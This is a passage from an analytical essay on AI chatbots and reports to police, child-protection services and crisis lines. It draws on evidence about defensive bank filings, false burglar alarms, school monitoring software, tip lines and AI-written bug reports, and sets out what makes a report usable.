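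An AI company faces even more pressure to over-report than a bank does. After a massacre, police will search the attacker's accounts, so someone will almost certainly discover a missed warning. In the bank example, when the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 100%, a fine of $44,600 is enough to make the bank report everything. The families' lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could cost OpenAI far more than that, while a needless referral takes a little staff time. The company has other reasons to hold back, such as keeping its users' trust, but the law does little to strengthen them.

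Takáts tested the model against American figures. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that receives the reports, complained of "defensive filing" by banks that thought it safest to report regardless of suspicion. Banks had even reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. However, prosecutors' priorities also changed after 2001, so the decline is only modest support for the theory.

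The best evidence against the idea that more reporting only adds weak reports comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they had not. Inspected banks went on to file more reports, particularly if the inspectors had taken action against them. They filed more high-quality reports as well as more weak ones.

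The two findings are compatible if Italian banks were initially reporting too little, because Takáts's model also predicts that some pressure improves reports. The kind of pressure may matter too. Italian inspectors looked at how a bank monitored its customers and might send it a letter of reprimand, whereas a lawsuit after a murder punishes one missed case. Regular inspections of an AI company's referral process would therefore be less likely to produce defensive reporting than huge damages for one failure to report.

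American banks now file far more reports than they did when Takáts wrote. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives a total of 4.7 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day. It also reports that over two years, federal tax investigators recommended prosecution in cases of which more than 87 per cent had a related bank filing. This shows that investigators use the filings, but not that the filings started the cases. Some of the filings may also have been routine reports of large cash transactions, of which there were 20.5 million. In October 2025 the Treasury unit told banks to send fewer reports of suspicious activity (Rubenfeld, 2025, *FinCEN continues US deregulatory push, telling banks to file fewer reports*).

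Takáts proposed lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. Charging a company to pass on a murder threat would be perverse, but a legislature could get some of the fee's effect by making each referral take more work, such as by requiring a named employee to read the conversation and fill in every important field.

### When the police stop answering

False automated reports can take police away from other work, as burglar alarms do. Studies of American cities have typically found that well over 90 per cent of alarm calls are false, usually because of an owner's mistake, a faulty sensor or a pet.

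In 2000 Salt Lake City stopped sending police to burglar alarms until a private guard sent by the alarm company had confirmed a problem. Police still answered panic and hold-up alarms, which a person sets off deliberately. Police trips to burglar alarms fell by about 90 per cent. Seattle introduced a similar policy in October 2024 and accepts video, sound or a witness as confirmation. Its police had gone to about 13,000 alarms the year before, and fewer than 4 per cent led to an arrest or a written crime report.

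Police could treat AI-prompted reports in the same way. A force that kept receiving worthless referrals from one company might ask for confirmation before sending anyone. A threat is harder to confirm than a broken window, because the company can't send a guard to check what a user intends. Dispatchers might also take less seriously any caller who said a chatbot had told them to ring, even one in real danger.

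### AI monitoring of pupils' accounts

Many American schools already use software that scans what children write and alerts an adult. Gaggle, one of the largest providers, monitors the accounts that schools give their pupils, and its staff review what the software flags. The Associated Press obtained records of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Over ten months, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts, including more than 200 from homework. Officials judged almost two-thirds of all the alerts to be non-issues.

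This is a good record for an alarm meant to catch rare dangers, since officials thought about 400 of the alerts deserved attention. The district was looking for common problems such as distress and bullying as well as plans for violence, and it had counsellors who could simply talk to a child. Its officials have defended the system as a way to reach pupils at risk of suicide.

The false alarms also affected students. In Lawrence, the software mistook the work of students in a photography class for nudity and removed the pictures from their accounts, and staff called the students in. Another student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Current and former students sued the district in 2025, arguing that the monitoring was an unconstitutional search.

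The worst outcomes have come where alerts go straight to the police. In an online chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of those examinations may have saved a life, but the figures don't record how many.

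Unlike an AI company's reviewers, staff at the Tennessee school knew the girl and could have asked her what she meant, yet she still went to jail.

### Tips that stopped attacks

The case for encouraging people to report is also strongest in schools. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 plots against American schools that were foiled between 2006 and 2018. Most were discovered because the plotter had told people or written about the plan, and friends and classmates were the most likely to have noticed. A chatbot can do a lot of good by urging a frightened classmate to tell someone that day.

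The study began with real plots, so it can't show how many similar tips led to nothing, and nobody knows how many of the plotters would have carried out their plans. Evaluations of school tip lines include the ordinary tips too. Elyse Thulin and colleagues (2024) examined about 18,000 tips that pupils in North Carolina had sent to an anonymous reporting system over four years. Around a tenth involved firearms. According to the programme's records, the tips stopped six planned school attacks, enabled more than 1,000 mental health interventions, and saved 109 people who were in an imminent suicidal crisis.

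On those figures, one tip in 3,000 stopped an attack and one in 165 saved someone from suicide. The programme judged this itself, and some of the 109 might have lived anyway. A randomised trial in Miami middle schools provides better evidence. Pupils whose schools received the reporting system and training later reported less exposure to violence than pupils in the trial's other schools.

North Carolina's system differs from a general police line in ways that may explain its success. Trained staff answer at all hours and can send questions back to the pupil, who stays anonymous. They pass the tip to a team at the pupil's school, and bring in the police if a life may be at risk. Pupils also learn beforehand what is worth reporting. Most adults who take a chatbot's advice to "contact the authorities" will have had no such training, but the chatbot can teach them some of this in the conversation.

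### What a small rise would mean with a billion users

Nobody knows how many extra reports chatbots will cause, but simple assumptions show which agencies they would affect most. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, 15 per cent of them live in the United States, and the chatbots' advice leads to one extra report for every 1,000 users over some period. The table compares the result with about 240 million emergency calls a year to 911, the 4.365 million child-abuse referrals, and the roughly 767,000 calls to the FBI's tip line in 2017. The last three columns each show the effect if every extra report went to that one service.

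| Extra reports per 1,000 users | Extra US reports a year | Rise in 911 calls | Rise in child-abuse referrals | Rise in calls to the FBI line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 150,000 | 0.06% | 3% | 20% |
| One a month | 1.8 million | 0.75% | 41% | 235% |
| One a week | 7.8 million | 3% | 179% | About 1,000% |

The smallest rise in calls would barely affect the 911 system, which could probably absorb even the largest, although some local centres are already short of staff. A specialist agency could struggle with far fewer extra reports. A chatbot that tells everyone worried about national security to call the FBI would therefore do more damage than one that often suggests 911, even if both were wrong equally often.

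Investigating the extra reports would take far more staff than answering the calls. If child-abuse hotlines received 150,000 extra calls and each took 15 minutes, about 20 full-time staff could answer them. But if agencies accepted the usual 47 per cent for investigation, they would have some 70,000 more families to investigate. If each caseworker handled 70 families a year, agencies would need about 1,000 more caseworkers. Without them, existing caseworkers would have to take time away from their current cases.

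The extra referrals might still be worthwhile. If one in 11 led to a confirmed case, as with the additional reports in Western Australia, agencies would find about 13,600 cases that they would otherwise have missed. But the Western Australian reports came from trained professionals, so a smaller share of chatbot users' reports would probably be confirmed. The table also omits any needless calls that chatbots may prevent by answering a worried person's question or sending them to a more suitable service.

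The largest change may be at crisis lines. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people a week, including about 270,000 in the United States if 15 per cent of them live there. If one in ten of those 270,000 contacted 988, the line would receive 27,000 contacts a week on top of roughly 150,000. Most people would welcome this if the line had enough counsellors. If it didn't, someone who had finally agreed to call might give up while waiting.

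### Signs of AI-prompted reports so far

No police force or child protection agency appears to publish a count of the reports it received because a chatbot recommended them. Intake forms don't usually include a question about this, and people may not mention it. Allan Brooks's emails and the false tip about the Philadelphia murder are two examples, but two are too few to tell how common such reports are.

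AI-generated pictures have also caused false emergency calls. In October 2025, police in several American towns asked teenagers to stop sending their parents fake pictures of a homeless man inside the family home as a prank. Some parents believed the pictures and called the police, who treated the calls as possible break-ins.

Reports that companies make about their own users are easier to count. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and over two-thirds more in the first half of 2026. Part of the rise may come from more users and better detection. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same person or image, so the number of offenders is probably smaller than the number of reports.

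Software maintainers have the most experience with AI-written tips. Daniel Stenberg leads the project behind curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, and used to offer cash to people who reported security flaws in it. By 2025, fewer than one report in 20 described a real flaw, and many of the reports were long, confidently worded and written by AI. He ended the payments in January 2026. But he had also praised researchers who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl and who checked the tools' findings before reporting them to him.

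### What makes a report usable

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, when a company reports child abuse, police can do most with information about the suspect, especially the internet address from which the file was uploaded, and whatever the company knows about the victim, including the child's location. They also need the file or chat and the time of the incident, with an explanation of what that time refers to. Grossman and colleagues found that many companies leave the time zone blank because they don't realise that it matters. An internet provider may assign the same address to different customers within a day, so a mistake of a few hours can lead police to the wrong house.

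A company that reports a threat to the authorities should include the chatbot's replies, which the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says investigators never received. It should also say whether an employee has read the whole conversation or only the flagged messages, and separate the user's words from the reviewer's interpretation. The San Francisco police couldn't make that distinction themselves because Anthropic hadn't given them the chats.

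Users need to provide much the same information in plainer form. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him report that the couple next door neglect their children. By default, it might write that he wishes to express grave concern about a sustained pattern of neglect. A screener can do little with that. The chatbot should ask what he has seen. He may answer that at eight o'clock last night two children, about four and six, knocked on his door and said they had been alone since breakfast. If the report also includes the flat number, the date and his phone number, a caseworker can act on it. If the children are alone again now, he should ring the emergency number first and write the report later.

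The AI should add nothing to the user's account of what happened. It shouldn't guess at the parents' drinking or call one evening a pattern. If he only heard the story from a woman upstairs, she should report it, because she can answer the screener's questions. If he has reported the family before, he should say so, since agencies struggle to connect separate reports about the same people and may treat one worrying history as several minor incidents.

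The user should also ask what will happen next and write down any reference number. The caller who warned the FBI about Cruz gave it nearly everything an investigator could want, but the bureau closed the case without passing the tip on. If a danger is serious and nobody seems to be responding, the chatbot should urge the user to call again or try the local police.
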